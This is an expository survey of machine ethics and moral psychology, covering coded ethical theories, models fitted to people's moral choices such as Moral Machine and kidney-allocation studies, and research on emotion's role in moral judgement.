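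That last step is doubtful. The worker's death does nothing to save the five, and on Mikhail's analysis it is a side effect, so the Kantian objection to using people as means does not obviously apply. If the case has been described wrongly, switching to a different theory will not correct the mistake.

The four theories split two against two, and someone must tell the agent which to follow. That may suit a user who is consistently Kantian or consistently utilitarian, but most people probably are not. If they weigh consequences in one case and follow a rule in the next, matching their judgement requires a model of when they switch.

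### "What if everyone did that?"

Psychologists have begun to describe kinds of human reasoning that neither Jeremy nor MedEthEx includes. Sydney Levine, who had tested Mikhail's act trees, studied one of these with other colleagues in *The logic of universalization guides moral judgment* (2020). People sometimes call an act wrong because of what would happen if everyone did it, even when one person doing it is harmless.

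In an example from Levine and colleagues, a new fishing hook catches far more fish than the old ones. One such hook will not damage the lake, but the fish will die out if many people use it. Suppose two villages of twenty families each have a lake that can withstand five new hooks. Two families would like to use the hook in the first village, and all twenty would in the second, but only one fisherman in each village is going to use it. Judged only by its effects, his act is equally acceptable in both villages, since he gains and nobody loses. A flat rule against the hook also treats the two cases the same. Levine and colleagues found that adults judge the act less acceptable when more people would like to do the same, and that children show a comparable pattern.

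This reasoning has also been written as a formal model, which judges the act by what would happen if everyone interested in doing it went ahead. Like a model of direct effects, it is simple and abstract, but it does better here because it includes the number of interested people, an input that a utilitarian designer would have no reason to collect.

Berreby, Bourgne and Ganascia (2017) implemented a related idea, rule utilitarianism, which picks the rule that would produce the most good if everybody followed it. In their example, the rule "do not steal" forbids theft even to feed a starving child. Universalisation as Levine and colleagues describe it is more flexible, because the verdict can change with the number of people who would want to act the same way. But the verdict also depends heavily on how the act is described. Ana would be both breaking a promise because something came up and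 stopping for a stranded driver. Promises would be worthless if everyone broke them whenever something came up, but the roads might be better if everyone stopped for stranded drivers.

People also make exceptions to rules they accept. Awad, Levine and colleagues (2022) surveyed 400 people about cutting the line in a delicatessen, at a bathroom and at an airport. Whether people find cutting acceptable depends on why someone wants to go ahead and how much it would inconvenience those waiting. For example, they judge cutting to ask for a spare napkin differently from cutting to order lunch.

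Levine and other colleagues have since proposed a broader explanation called resource-rational contractualism. On this view, an ideal moral judgement is one that everyone affected would agree to after rational bargaining. Real bargaining takes too long for everyday life, so people use shortcuts. They may follow a rule that usually gives the result people would have agreed on, add up an action's good and bad effects, or imagine what the bargaining would produce. They can set a rule aside when the person it protects would obviously accept the exception.

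Ana could reason like this without phoning her friend. Her friend would probably release her if she offered to pay for a taxi, so she can stop and pay for the taxi later.

The theory explains how people can follow rules and still know when to break them. The universalisation experiments support one of its shortcuts, but they don't show that agreement underlies the rest of moral judgement. An old objection to basing ethics on bargaining is that people with little to offer get poor terms. The stranger in the rain has nothing Ana needs, but that doesn't weaken his claim on her. Contractualists usually answer by restricting what counts as a fair bargain, but choosing those restrictions requires moral judgement before any bargaining starts.

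### Calculations that nobody can finish

People and machines need shortcuts because, for many problems, they can't simply work out the best action. A relief coordinator deciding which of 60 villages will receive aid has about 1.15 × 10^18 possible selections. A computer that checked a billion of them per second would need more than 36 years, and adding ten villages would multiply that time by 1,024.

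Computer scientists call a problem intractable if no practical method can solve all of its large cases exactly. In *On the computational complexity of ethics* (2024), Jakob Stenseke, a philosopher at Lund University, applied this idea to problems from consequentialism, deontology and virtue ethics, and concluded that most of them face tractability issues. His *How to build nice robots* (2025) studies how developers could give machines capacities for moral reasoning and action.

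One difficulty is the number of combinations. Another is uncertainty, because each action may have several possible results, and each result opens further choices. Other people add to the difficulty because they respond to what the agent does and may be trying to predict it.

Rules avoid some of this work, since checking whether a statement is a lie doesn't require forecasting everything that will follow from it. But a rule against using harm as a means requires the agent to trace causes through a whole plan, and Lindner, Mattmüller and Nebel (2020) proved that the difficulty of judging plans varies with the ethical principle. Kant's test of universal law can also take a lot of work because, as Rautenbach and Keet point out, it involves constructing an imaginary world in which everyone follows the same principle.

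These limits apply to people because they come from the problems, regardless of the hardware. If the brain is a finite system that computes, it cannot exactly solve problems that no feasible computation can solve exactly. Stenseke argues that theories of human moral thinking should respect this limit. An exact utilitarian calculator may be a good model of someone choosing between two options, but it cannot match the process by which someone plans a famine-relief campaign.

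Intractability results usually concern the hardest cases, so the relief coordinator may find an excellent plan quickly without being able to prove that it is the best one. The results also don't refute utilitarianism, since its defenders can treat the greatest good as the standard for a right action and recommend simpler methods for choosing one. Finally, the results don't show which shortcuts people take, so a programmer could pick different ones and build an agent that is as fast as a person but makes different mistakes.

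### What explicit rules are good for

Critics usually complain that coded theories are rigid. *Computational Machine Ethics* describes logic-based systems as suited to well-defined settings, because developers currently have to encode all the relevant information by hand. Some philosophers go further and deny that anyone could write ethics down as rules, a claim that depends on how people learn from experience.

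Explicit rules, though, can be inspected and checked for consistency. MedEthEx's rule fits into one sentence, so a hospital committee could read it, object that "any preventable harm" is too low a threshold for pressing a frightened patient again, and have it changed. Because the rule is in logical form, Anderson and colleagues could also check its consistency automatically across all cases. People, by contrast, may answer the same trolley case differently depending on what they read just before it.

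Sometimes a developer can prove how an agent will choose. Louise Dennis, Michael Fisher and Winfield (2015) used model checking, a method that examines every possible run of a modelled system, on a version of the consequence engine. They showed that the robot selects an action it predicts will leave the human in the hole only if it predicts the same for every other action. Nobody could prove this about a human lifeguard, but the proof covers only the robot's predictions. The human may still fall in if the simulation is wrong about how fast they are walking.

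Explicit rules can also allow exceptions. Several researchers use non-monotonic logic, which lets a program withdraw a conclusion when it receives new information. Ramanayake and Nallur (2024) let an elder-care robot break a rule temporarily when cases based on expert knowledge support it. Such a robot is less rigid than Jeremy, but its flexibility is limited to the exceptions and cases that people have given it.

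Researchers know little about how closely coded theories match human verdicts. Nearly half of the top-down papers that *Computational Machine Ethics* examined contain no evaluation, and the rest typically check whether the system follows its own theory. Jeremy would pass that test by adding correctly, even if people disagreed with its verdicts. Most bottom-up papers include an evaluation, often a comparison with human answers, which is easier to arrange when the system has learned from such answers. The field has no standard way to compare systems.

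## Models fitted to people's moral choices

A designer who doesn't want to pick an ethical theory can collect people's answers to moral cases and fit a model to them. The promise charge in Ana's formula could be estimated this way. Researchers usually collect the answers as pairwise comparisons, in which a person chooses between two options. One choice between two patients reveals little about how much someone cares about age or need, but a few hundred choices narrow it down considerably.

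### Learning weights from choices

Suppose Rosa has to decide which of two patients should receive the only available kidney. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) presented the two patients below to people in the United States. The weights are invented for this example.

| Feature | Patient A | Patient B | Difference | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
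| Years of life gained | 25 | 20 | 5 | 0.10 | +0.5 |
| Elderly dependents | 2 | 1 | 1 | 0.40 | +0.4 |
| Years on the waiting list | 5 | 7 | −2 | 0.20 | −0.4 |
| Weekly work hours afterwards | 10 | 30 | −20 | 0.01 | −0.2 |
| Steps above normal weight | 0 | 1 | −1 | −0.20 | +0.2 |

The contributions add up to 0.5 in favour of A. If U is a patient's total score, the logistic formula turns the difference between the two scores into a probability:

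P(Rosa chooses A) = 1/(1 + e^(−(U(A) − U(B))))

Equal scores give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 0.5 gives about 0.62, and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. Statisticians call this logistic regression or, when it describes choices between pairs, a Bradley-Terry model.

The weights start at arbitrary values. A program calculates the probability of each choice Rosa made, multiplies these probabilities, and changes the weights step by step to make the product larger. If she chose A here, lowering the weight on waiting from 0.2 to 0.1 would raise the probability of her choice from 0.62 to 0.67. The same change would also lower the probability of any other choice in which she favoured a patient mainly because he had waited longer, so the final weights are a compromise among all her answers.

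The formula is linear in every feature, so the twentieth extra year of life adds as much to a patient's score as the first. If each step up the weight scale lowers the score by 0.2, an underweight patient scores 0.2 more than one of normal weight, which is probably not what Rosa thinks.

A predicted probability of 0.62 can also have different causes. Rosa may waver, choosing A on some days and B on others. Or she may be perfectly consistent but respond to something the five features leave out, or combine those features in a way that no weighted sum can reproduce. In either case, the fitted model treats the variation it can't explain as chance.

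### The Moral Machine models

Researchers first fitted such models on a very large scale using data from the Moral Machine, a website that shows visitors a self-driving car whose brakes have failed. Visitors choose whether the car should stay on course or swerve, and each choice kills a different group. The groups are drawn from 20 kinds of character, including girls, elderly men, female doctors and dogs, and some pedestrians are crossing against the light. A typical session has 13 dilemmas.

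Noothigattu, Gaikwad and colleagues (2017), in *A Voting-Based System for Ethical Decision Making*, used 18,254,285 of these comparisons from 1,303,778 visitors, or about 14 each. They fitted a separate set of weights for each visitor, then combined these into one model that summarised everyone's preferences. Faced with a new dilemma, a car would use the summary model to predict how people would rank the options, then apply a voting rule to the predicted rankings. The researchers intended the system only for cases where the car had no technical way to avoid the collision and the law did not specify what to do.

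Noothigattu and colleagues proved that the choice of voting rule hardly matters under their model of preferences, although different rules can in general pick different winners from the same votes. There, all the common rules accept the option with the highest typical score, which is a weighted sum of the option's features. The car can therefore calculate scores instead of holding a vote. Leaving aside whether a population's average verdict should carry any authority, a system built from the opinions of 1.3 million people chooses in much the same way as the table for Rosa.

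They also warned that fitted probabilities may not measure how much more people value one patient than another. A parallel study by other researchers collected choices between eight types of kidney patient from 289 online workers, and used the resulting weights to represent the social benefit of treating each type. But if people prefer a young patient to an old one 90 per cent of the time, they don't necessarily value the young patient nine times as much, because nearly all of them may have only a slight preference.

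Fourteen answers give little evidence about one person's weights on 20 characters and several circumstances. In *A Computational Model of Commonsense Moral Decision Making*, Kim, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues (2018) therefore broke the characters down into 18 more abstract features, so that a choice involving a female doctor also provides evidence about women and about doctors. They also treated each person's weights as a variation on the weights of a group, such as the people of one country. If a group that values infants highly also tends to value pregnant women, a visitor's choices about infants help predict her choices about pregnant women before she has made any.

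Kim and colleagues tested this on people who had completed a full session, using their first eight answers to predict their last five. They compared their model with three simpler ones. Two gave everybody the same weights, and the third fitted separate weights to each person's answers alone. As the sample grew from 4 to 128 people, accuracy improved for their model and the two with shared weights, but not for the third, which still had only eight answers per person to learn from. Group data therefore helps predict a stranger's choices, though the predictions may be based on an opinion she has never expressed.

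They also examined 22,451 answers from 1,727 people in the United States and found that people took longer over dilemmas for which the model's prediction was close to 0.5. They regard this as evidence that the model represents how people resolve dilemmas, but it is fairly weak evidence. Close decisions probably take longer whatever method a person uses, and any model that identifies them would show the same pattern.

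In *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization*, Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths (2019) investigated what a weighted sum misses. They fitted three simple models to 15,226,477 dilemmas in which an empty car must hit one of two groups of pedestrians. The first model added up a value for each character. The second left out the characters and applied two principles, a penalty for making the car swerve and another for crossing illegally. The third combined the first two and had 22 adjustable numbers. They also trained a neural network with more than 3,000 adjustable numbers on essentially the same inputs, which it could combine in any way.

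They tested all four models on answers held back from training. With little data, the simple models did very well and the network did badly. As the data grew, the simple models stayed at about the same level while the network improved and eventually overtook them. The network had no extra information about the dilemmas, so its lead must have come mainly from how it combined the inputs, which let it capture patterns in people's choices that a plain sum could not express.

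Finding those patterns by hand would have been difficult, because even a basic description of the dilemmas produces more than 11,000 three-way combinations of features. Looking at a simple model's largest errors doesn't help much either. In the largest one, 649 people had faced a choice between killing four humans and killing a dog and three cats, and over 99 per cent of them had apparently chosen to kill the humans. The simple model and the network both predicted the opposite, so the data were more likely to be at fault than the model. Agrawal and colleagues explain the problem with a short equation, in which *y* is a recorded answer, *f* is the true pattern behind people's answers, *g* is the simple model, and σ² measures random variation:

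average of (*y* − *g*)² = average of (*f* − *g*)² + σ²

A better model can reduce only the first term on the right. They therefore compared the simple model with the network instead of the raw answers, and added principles for differences between the groups, such as age and sex, which closed much of the gap. The comparison also suggested three more specific effects, including an age of responsibility and a tendency to dehumanise criminals, and they confirmed all three in separate experiments.

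### Asking the same question again

A researcher can only tell how much of a fitted model's error is random variation by asking the same person the same question more than once. Surveys that collect moral preferences for AI almost never do this. Boerstler and colleagues did, in two studies that recruited 30 and 82 people. They asked each person to judge 60 pairs of kidney patients in each of ten sessions over two weeks. Many dropped out, and the results cover the 19 people in the first study and 52 in the second who answered at least 300 times.

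Most pairs were random combinations of features, but six appeared in every session, and twice per session in Study Two. The researchers swapped the patients between left and right and shuffled the order of the features to make repeated pairs harder to recognise. They designed three of the six pairs to be uncontroversial and three to divide opinion. A person's response stability on a pair is the percentage of times they gave their most frequent answer. Someone who chose the same patient eight times out of ten has a stability of 80 per cent, and the lowest possible value is 50 per cent.

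| Repeated case in Study Two | Answers for the more popular patient | Average stability |
|---|---|---|
| Uncontroversial 1 | 99.2% | 99.0% |
| Uncontroversial 2 | 99.7% | 99.6% |
| Uncontroversial 3 | 99.5% | 99.4% |
| Controversial 1 (Rosa's case) | 63.2% | 85.8% |
| Controversial 2 | 52.9% | 86.4% |
| Controversial 3 | 71.9% | 87.9% |

The two columns show why it matters whether a model represents a population or a person. On the second controversial case, a model that gives the same verdict for everyone can match at most 52.9 per cent of the answers, while one that gave each participant's usual answer would match about 86 per cent.

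People varied widely around these averages. On the controversial cases, some never changed their answer and others chose each patient equally often. Only five of the 52 gave the same answer every time on all six cases. In Study One, which used four features instead of five, people were more consistent on the cases meant to be controversial, at 89.7 to 95.3 per cent, but only one of those cases really divided opinion.

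Carelessness doesn't seem to explain the changes. In Study Two, participants had to confirm each choice and could go back, but they went back in fewer than 2 per cent of trials on any repeated case. They also took longer to give answers that departed from their usual one, averaging 13.7 seconds against 9.1 on the second controversial case, for example. The need to compare many features at once doesn't explain the changes well either, because the patients in one uncontroversial case differed on all five features and people still gave the same answer 99 per cent of the time.

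Close calls better explain why people changed their answers. Boerstler and colleagues fitted weights to each participant's choices and calculated how far apart the two patients' scores were. On the controversial cases, people were more stable when the gap between the scores was larger (the rank correlation was 0.54). Part of this correlation may come from the method, because the researchers fitted the weights to answers that included the repeated cases. A person who kept switching on a case would have pulled its two scores together. The finding still makes sense, because someone who thinks two patients have almost equal claims can choose either without having changed their mind. The researchers point out that such indifference might count as a stable strategy.

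This makes models harder to fit. When every feature favours the same patient, a person's answer reveals very little about their weights, because almost any weights would predict it. The informative cases are near the balance point, where people's answers are least reliable.

The researchers also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models of the same person agreed across all possible pairs of patients. In Study Two, using a method that combines many decision trees, the average agreement was 79.6 per cent. As a control, they invented a chooser who always applied the same fixed rule, starting with the longest wait and using the other features to break ties. Models fitted to different sessions of this chooser agreed only 88.6 per cent of the time. More than half of the disagreement between models of the same person would therefore have arisen even if everyone had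 chosen consistently, because one session provides too few answers to identify a rule.

Boerstler and colleagues were surprised that models of two different people agreed 73.4 per cent of the time, only about six points less than two models of the same person. To compare different people, they fitted each model to all of a person's sessions, but to compare a person with themselves, they fitted each model to only one session. Models fitted to more data are more stable, so the comparison probably understates how much more people agree with themselves than with others.

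### How people explain their choices

Keswani, Conitzer and colleagues (2025) studied the process behind people's verdicts rather than the verdicts' stability. For *Can AI Model the Complexities of Human Moral Decision-Making?*, they interviewed 20 members of the American public in 2024. Each participant imagined serving on a hospital committee designing rules for allocating kidneys. They discussed which features should count, chose between patients in three pairs, and explained their choices. Two of the pairs came from the controversial cases in Boerstler and colleagues' study.

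In one of those pairs, patient A would gain 10 years of life, has one dependent and has waited 5 years. Patient B would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited 3 years. Twelve of the 20 participants chose A. One thought the other considerations cancelled out and chose the patient who had waited longer. Another chose A because ten more years could mean leaving behind a young adult instead of a child. A model that predicts A would be right about both participants, but if the waiting times were swapped, the first would presumably switch to B and the second would have no reason to.

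Half of the participants used thresholds or other rules that don't fit a linear weighted sum. Three considered whether a patient had dependents but not how many. One of them explained that losing a parent is enormous suffering whether it happens to one child or two. Several ignored small differences in waiting time, and some counted waiting time only once it reached about five years, because they had learned that patients on dialysis live five to ten years on average.

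The weight participants gave to one feature could also depend on others. Two gave weight to child dependents only if the children were young, or if the patient was young enough for that to be likely. A third gave time on the waiting list more weight in one pair because the patients in it were more alike in other respects than those in another pair. A weighted sum would count a year of waiting the same in every pair.

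People who used the same feature sometimes had different reasons for it. Some counted heavy drinking against a patient because it might damage the new kidney, while others held the patient responsible for past behaviour. A model could fit both groups with the same negative weight on alcohol. If the patient had since completed treatment and stopped drinking, only the first group's reason would largely disappear. The model would still apply the same weight for both groups, so it would fail to respond to their reasons, and this failure could not be detected from its agreement with them on the original cases.

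Six participants expressed uncertainty about their judgements, and four changed their opinions during the interview. One of the four had dismissed work hours as irrelevant, then began using them as a sign of the patient's future quality of life. Some of these changes happened because the interviewer asked for reasons, so a survey that only records clicks might miss them. It might also record an opinion that the person would give up after a minute's discussion.

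Interviews also have weaknesses, since people may construct a tidy explanation for a choice they made on other grounds. Keswani and colleagues saw a version of this problem when they described five decision strategies, including going with one's gut, and asked participants how well each matched their own. Many picked a weighted sum as the best match but could not give exact weights, and they often confused the strategy they had used with one they would recommend as policy. The researchers found the reasons people gave for particular choices more informative. The interviews are good evidence that thresholds and interactions feature in people's moral reasoning about kidney allocation, but with only 20 participants, they are not good evidence of how common these features are in the wider public.

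### Two rules with nearly the same answers

Suppose that Rosa treats dependents as a yes-or-no matter, as three of the interviewees did. Her score for a patient is the number of decades of life gained, plus 1.5 if the patient has any dependents. A modeller who doesn't know this fits a weighted sum instead, giving one point for each decade and 0.9 for each dependent. Here are two cases:

| | Rosa: any dependents | Model: number of dependents |
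|---|---|---|
| Case 1, A: 1 decade, 2 dependents | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 1.8 = 2.8 |
| Case 1, B: 2 decades, no dependents | 2 | 2 |
| Verdict in case 1 | A | A |
| Case 2, A: 1 decade, 1 dependent | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 1 + 0.9 = 1.9 |
| Case 2, B: 2 decades, no dependents | 2 | 2 |
| Verdict in case 2 | A | B |

Case 2 differs from case 1 only in that A has one dependent instead of two. This makes no difference to Rosa, but it reverses the model's verdict.

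Cases like the second are uncommon. If patients can gain zero, one or two decades and have zero, one or two dependents, there are nine possible patients and 36 pairs of different patients. Rosa and the model choose the same patient in 31 pairs and different patients in two. In the other three, Rosa considers the patients equal because they differ only in having one dependent or two. If she tosses a coin for those three, the model will predict about 90 per cent of her choices across all 36 pairs.

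No other weight on the number of dependents would do better. The model can match Rosa's choice in case 2 only if it gives one dependent more weight than a decade of life. But she would also choose a patient with one decade and one dependent over a patient with no decades and two dependents, and the model can match that choice only if it gives one dependent less weight than a decade. The modeller could solve this by replacing the number of dependents with a yes-or-no feature for whether the patient has any, but an accuracy of 90 per cent would not reveal the need for this change. They might reasonably assume that Rosa was wavering in the other 10 per cent of cases.

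### A model that can learn thresholds

Cousins, Keswani and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Cognitively-Faithful Decision-Making Models to Improve AI Alignment*, built a model that can learn a threshold without being told to look for one. It works in two stages. The first converts each feature into points by a separate rule, which can be a straight line, a step, a curve that flattens out, or zero for a feature that the person ignores. The second stage combines the points for each patient and compares the results. In the version closest to the logistic model, this gives:

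P(A) = 1/(1 + e^(−(*h*₁(A) + *h*₂(A) + … − *h*₁(B) − *h*₂(B) − …)))

Each *h* is the rule that assigns points for one feature. If every *h* just multiplies the feature's value by a weight, the formula is ordinary logistic regression. Rosa's rule would be an *h* for dependents that jumps from 0 to 1.5 at one dependent and then stays flat.

Cousins and colleagues derived the general form from a few conditions on how a person chooses. Swapping the order of the options should not affect the choice. The probabilities of choosing A over B and B over C should determine the probability of choosing A over C. (With the logistic curve, if the first two are both 0.7, the third is about 0.84.) The effects of changing two features separately should determine the effect of changing both. Together with a technical condition, these imply that each feature has its own points rule and that the points are added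 up. To allow for interactions, such as the one between dependents and a patient's age, they relaxed the condition on changing two features so that the value of one feature can change the points rules for the others.

They tested the model on Boerstler and colleagues' data, using 15 people from Study One and 40 from Study Two. For each person they fitted the model to 70 per cent of the answers, predicted the other 30 per cent, and repeated this 20 times with different splits. They also invented five choosers who followed rules like those in the interviews, so that they could check the results against a known process. The average accuracies for some of the models were:

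| Model | Study One | Study Two | Invented choosers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-stage | .90 | .90 | .89 |
| Logistic | .90 | .89 | .85 |
| Small neural network | .89 | .86 | .87 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | .86 | .85 | .87 |
| Single decision tree | .83 | .79 | .82 |

For real people, the two-stage model did no better than plain logistic regression in Study One and one point better in Study Two, a difference that means very little given standard deviations of .05 or .06. A simple weighted sum therefore predicts an individual's choices about as well as anything else the researchers tried. This is an achievement, because always picking the patient on the left would be right only about half the time. The neural network did not outperform the simpler models as it had with millions of Moral Machine answers, perhaps because a few hundred answers from each person are too few to reveal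 a subtle pattern.

The benefit of the two-stage model is that researchers can use it to see how choices were made. One of the invented choosers gave a point to the patient with more life to gain, a point to any patient with dependents, and a point to any patient who had waited more than six years, with some random noise added. The fitted points rules showed the jumps at one dependent and at six years, while the logistic model showed only sloping lines. Yet the two-stage model, which gave a fairly faithful account of the process, was only slightly more accurate than the misleading logistic model (.76 versus .74).

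For one real participant in Study One, the corresponding figures were .78 and .76. According to the two-stage model, this person mostly ignored past crimes, considered life gained only when the patient had no dependents, and gave much more weight to the difference between zero and one dependent than to the difference between one and two. The logistic model identified the important features and the irrelevant one, but neither of the other two patterns.

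Cousins and colleagues describe the participant's rule for dependents as approximately a threshold. The patients had only zero, one or two dependents, so the rule could also be a gentler kind of diminishing return. Including a patient with five dependents might have distinguished the two. The results for invented choosers show that the method can recover a decision process when that process is known. For real people, the evidence that the model matches their decision process is that the fitted curves resemble what people said in interviews, but those interviews were with different people from the ones whose choices were used to fit the model. Cousins and colleagues acknowledge that their model still needs testing with users.

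### How much better could a model do?

If Rosa gives her usual answer to a case 86 per cent of the time, a model that always gives the same verdict on that case can agree with her at most 86 per cent of the time, so her stability limits the model's accuracy. The two-stage model's 90 per cent accuracy is higher than the 86 to 88 per cent stability on controversial cases, but this does not necessarily mean that the model has reached or passed the limit.

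The two figures describe different cases, though. Cousins and colleagues removed the repeated cases from their data, so their tests used random pairs of patients. Many of these pairs are easy because one patient is clearly better off on the features that matter to the person choosing. If a quarter of the pairs were as unsteady as the three controversial cases in Study Two, and the rest were as steady as the three uncontroversial ones, the limit would be about 96 per cent. If half were unsteady, it would be about 93 per cent. On those assumptions, a model with 90 per cent accuracy would still fail to capture three to six percentage points of consistent behaviour, which might include thresholds like Rosa's. Nobody knows the real proportion, because no one asked participants about the random pairs twice.

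Stability scores are also slightly too high. Someone who answered by tossing a coin would rarely split 20 answers evenly, so their more frequent answer would make up about 59 per cent of the total on average, even though nobody could predict their next answer with better than 50 per cent accuracy. A better estimate of the limit would need repeated answers to a random sample of pairs.

Even a model that reached the limit would have done so on a narrow task. The participants were Americans recruited online who had no stake in the outcome, and Boerstler and colleagues note that doctors or kidney patients might be more or less consistent. The researchers also chose in advance which four or five facts about each patient would count. Several interviewees said they would want to know more before making a firm judgement, and that the extra information might change it. A fitted model could be programmed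 to report a close call, but it cannot work out which further fact about the patients would settle it.

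## Emotion in moral judgement and in models of it

People who chose between kidney patients may have felt something for the patients' children, but none of the models described so far has a component for such feelings. How much this omission matters depends on the role emotion plays in moral judgement. Psychologists and philosophers still disagree about that role, partly because the best-known experiments support narrower conclusions than people often draw from them.

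### Greene's brain scans

Most people approve of turning a trolley away from five people and towards one, but disapprove of pushing a large stranger off a footbridge so that his body stops the trolley. *An fMRI Investigation of Emotional Engagement in Moral Judgment* (Greene et al., 2001) proposed that the thought of pushing someone to his death arouses a stronger emotional response, and that this explains the different verdicts. The study tested the idea with functional magnetic resonance imaging, which measures brain activity through changes in blood flow.

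They ran two experiments, each with nine participants, who lay in the scanner and judged the proposed action in each of 60 dilemmas "appropriate" or "inappropriate". Some dilemmas, such as whether to take a bus or a train, had nothing to do with morality. The researchers classed a moral dilemma as personal if the action was likely to cause serious bodily harm to particular people and did more than redirect an existing threat. Pushing the stranger meets this definition. Turning the trolley doesn't, because it only redirects a threat, and neither does keeping the money from a lost wallet.

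During the personal dilemmas, participants showed more activity in several areas that earlier studies had linked to emotion, and less in areas linked to working memory. The scans could not show that emotion affected the verdicts, since people might judge the push wrong first and feel horror afterwards. Greene and colleagues therefore also measured response times. If people have an automatic aversion to pushing, approving of it should take longer, because they must overcome that aversion. Participants did take longer to approve of the action than to reject it in the personal dilemmas, while the two answers took about equally long in the other dilemmas.

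These results became the founding evidence for dual-process theory. In a second scanning study, *The neural bases of cognitive conflict and control in moral judgment* (2004), Greene and colleagues found that people also use brain areas associated with abstract reasoning and cognitive control to resolve difficult personal dilemmas.

A reanalysis has weakened the response-time evidence. Christensen and Gomila (2026), in *Rethinking Moral Judgment*, report that McGuire and colleagues removed some poorly designed dilemmas from Greene's data and found that the key difference between personal and impersonal dilemmas disappeared. A few poorly designed dilemmas can produce such a difference. Suppose ten people answer ten hard dilemmas, taking six seconds on each, and half of them approve of the act each time. They also answer five easy dilemmas about outrageous acts, which all ten reject in three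 seconds. Approvals then average 6 seconds and rejections 4.5, even though approvals were no slower than rejections in any single dilemma.

Christensen, Gomila and others later wrote a new set of dilemmas that separately varied whether the harm was personal, whether it was avoidable, whether it was a means to the goal, and whether the agent benefited. Participants rated each action from 1 ("I don't do it") to 7 ("I do it"). They answered quickly when their rating was near either end of the scale and slowly when it was near the middle, whether the harm was personal or impersonal. A slow answer therefore probably means that the person found the choice difficult, and is poor evidence of utilitarian reasoning. Emotion was still linked to verdicts, because the dilemmas that a separate group rated as more arousing drew more deontological answers.

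### Patients who feel less

Brain damage allows a more direct test of whether emotion affects verdicts. *Damage to the prefrontal cortex increases utilitarian moral judgements* (Koenigs, Young and colleagues, 2007) studied six patients with damage to the ventromedial prefrontal cortex, an area low in the middle of the frontal lobes that people need for normal social emotions. The patients' intelligence was largely intact, but family reports and clinical interviews indicated severe losses of empathy, embarrassment and guilt. The researchers compared them with twelve healthy people and twelve people with damage elsewhere in the brain, using 50 scenarios adapted from Greene's set.

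All three groups gave similar answers to the 18 non-moral and 11 impersonal scenarios. They also agreed on eight of the 21 personal ones, such as whether to abandon one's baby to avoid the burden of caring for it, which everyone or almost everyone rejected. The patients differed on the remaining 13. One of these asked about smothering a baby to save a number of people. In every one of the 13, a larger share of patients than of either comparison group approved of the action, and overall their odds of approving were 4.7 times those of the healthy group. (If half of the healthy group approved, odds 4.7 times as high would mean that about 82 per cent of the patients did.)

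This is stronger evidence than the scans that emotion affects moral verdicts, but the effect is selective, since the patients judged 37 of the 50 scenarios much as other people did. The study also had only six patients, and their difference from the healthy group only just reached the usual threshold for statistical significance. Other researchers have found the same pattern in people with traumatic brain injuries and with a form of frontotemporal dementia. *Reduced empathic concern leads to utilitarian moral judgments in trait alexithymia*, which lists these studies, suggests that such patients find harming someone less aversive because they feel less empathy. If so, people can give a "utilitarian" answer because they care less about the one victim, without caring more about the people saved.

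The patients are not simply unemotional, though. In the ultimatum game, one player proposes how to split a sum of money, and neither gets anything if the other refuses. Patients with this kind of damage refuse unfair offers unusually often, and *The role of social cognition in decision making* treats this as a reason to doubt any simple explanation based on reduced emotion. Koenigs and colleagues reply that the damage weakens concern for others but also leaves patients prone to anger when provoked, for instance by an unfair offer. The patients also have trouble with intentions. *Comparing and Contrasting the Cognitive Effects of Hippocampal and Ventromedial Prefrontal Cortex*, a review of brain-damage studies, reports that they judge attempted and accidental harms mainly by the outcome. They may therefore differ from other people partly in how they represent a case.

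Damage to the hippocampus, a structure essential for memory, has the opposite effect. McCormick, Rosenthal and colleagues (2016), in *Hippocampal Damage Increases Deontological Responses during Moral Decision Making*, found that patients with this damage approved of the utilitarian option less often than healthy people did. The patients were also more aroused, as measured by sweating on the skin. Together, the studies of the two kinds of damage make it likely that emotional arousal has some influence on judgements about difficult personal dilemmas, though neither study separates the effect of emotion from the other effects of the damage.

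### A drug that makes people more reluctant

In *Serotonin selectively influences moral judgment and behavior through effects on harm aversion* (2010), Crockett and colleagues altered brain chemistry in healthy people. They compared citalopram, an antidepressant that enhances serotonin's action, with a placebo and with atomoxetine, which acts on a different brain chemical. According to NEJM's summary, there were 24 volunteers. Each took all three at different times, without knowing which was which.

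Participants who took citalopram were less likely to endorse harming one person to save many, but only when the harm was emotionally vivid. *How serotonin shapes moral judgment and behavior* (Siegel and Crockett, 2013) reports that participants with high empathy scores accounted for almost all of this effect.

Siegel and Crockett suggest that serotonin strengthens the tendency to withdraw from anything unpleasant, which could explain the drug's effect without greater concern for the victim. Dilemmas usually ask whether it is permissible to act, so a person who withdraws answers "no". They cite an experiment by Pastötter and colleagues that separates withdrawal from concern for the victim. Negative emotions made participants more likely to say "no" both when asked whether harming one person was permissible and when asked whether *not* harming him was permissible, where "no" is the utilitarian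 answer.

In a later experiment with real harm, participants traded money against mildly painful electric shocks, some for themselves and some for another person. *Dissociable Effects of Serotonin and Dopamine on the Valuation of Harm* reports that citalopram made them more averse to harming either one. Serotonin thus affects how people weigh harm, but the effect is not specifically moral because it also applies to harm to themselves.

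### Bitter drinks and harsh verdicts

Someone horrified at the thought of pushing a stranger off a bridge is responding to the case, and perhaps to a good reason not to push him. Some psychologists make the stronger claim that a feeling unrelated to the case can change how people judge it. They often study disgust, because a foul smell or taste can cause it when nobody has done anything wrong.

In a well-known experiment by Eskine, Kacinik and Prinz (2011), 57 people drank something bitter, sweet or neutral and then judged the behaviour described in six short stories. Those given the bitter drink judged the behaviour more harshly. If such effects were large and common, a model of human judgement would need to account for incidental influences such as taste.

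Landy and Goodwin (2015), in *Does Incidental Disgust Amplify Moral Judgment?*, combined 50 published and unpublished studies of this kind. The average effect was *d* = 0.11, which means a randomly chosen disgusted participant would judge more harshly than a randomly chosen comparison participant about 53 per cent of the time, against 50 per cent if disgust had no effect. Researchers are also more likely to publish studies that find an effect, and correcting for this lowered the estimate to −0.01.

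The small uncorrected effect was strongest for tastes and smells, so the bitter drink was a good candidate for having a real effect. *Reexamining the Effect of Gustatory Disgust on Moral Judgment* (Ghelfi et al., 2020) repeated that experiment in several laboratories. Its estimates were all compatible with no effect, and some were in the opposite direction to the one predicted. FORRT's *A Bad Taste in the Mouth*, an entry in an online record of replications, lists the replication as failed.

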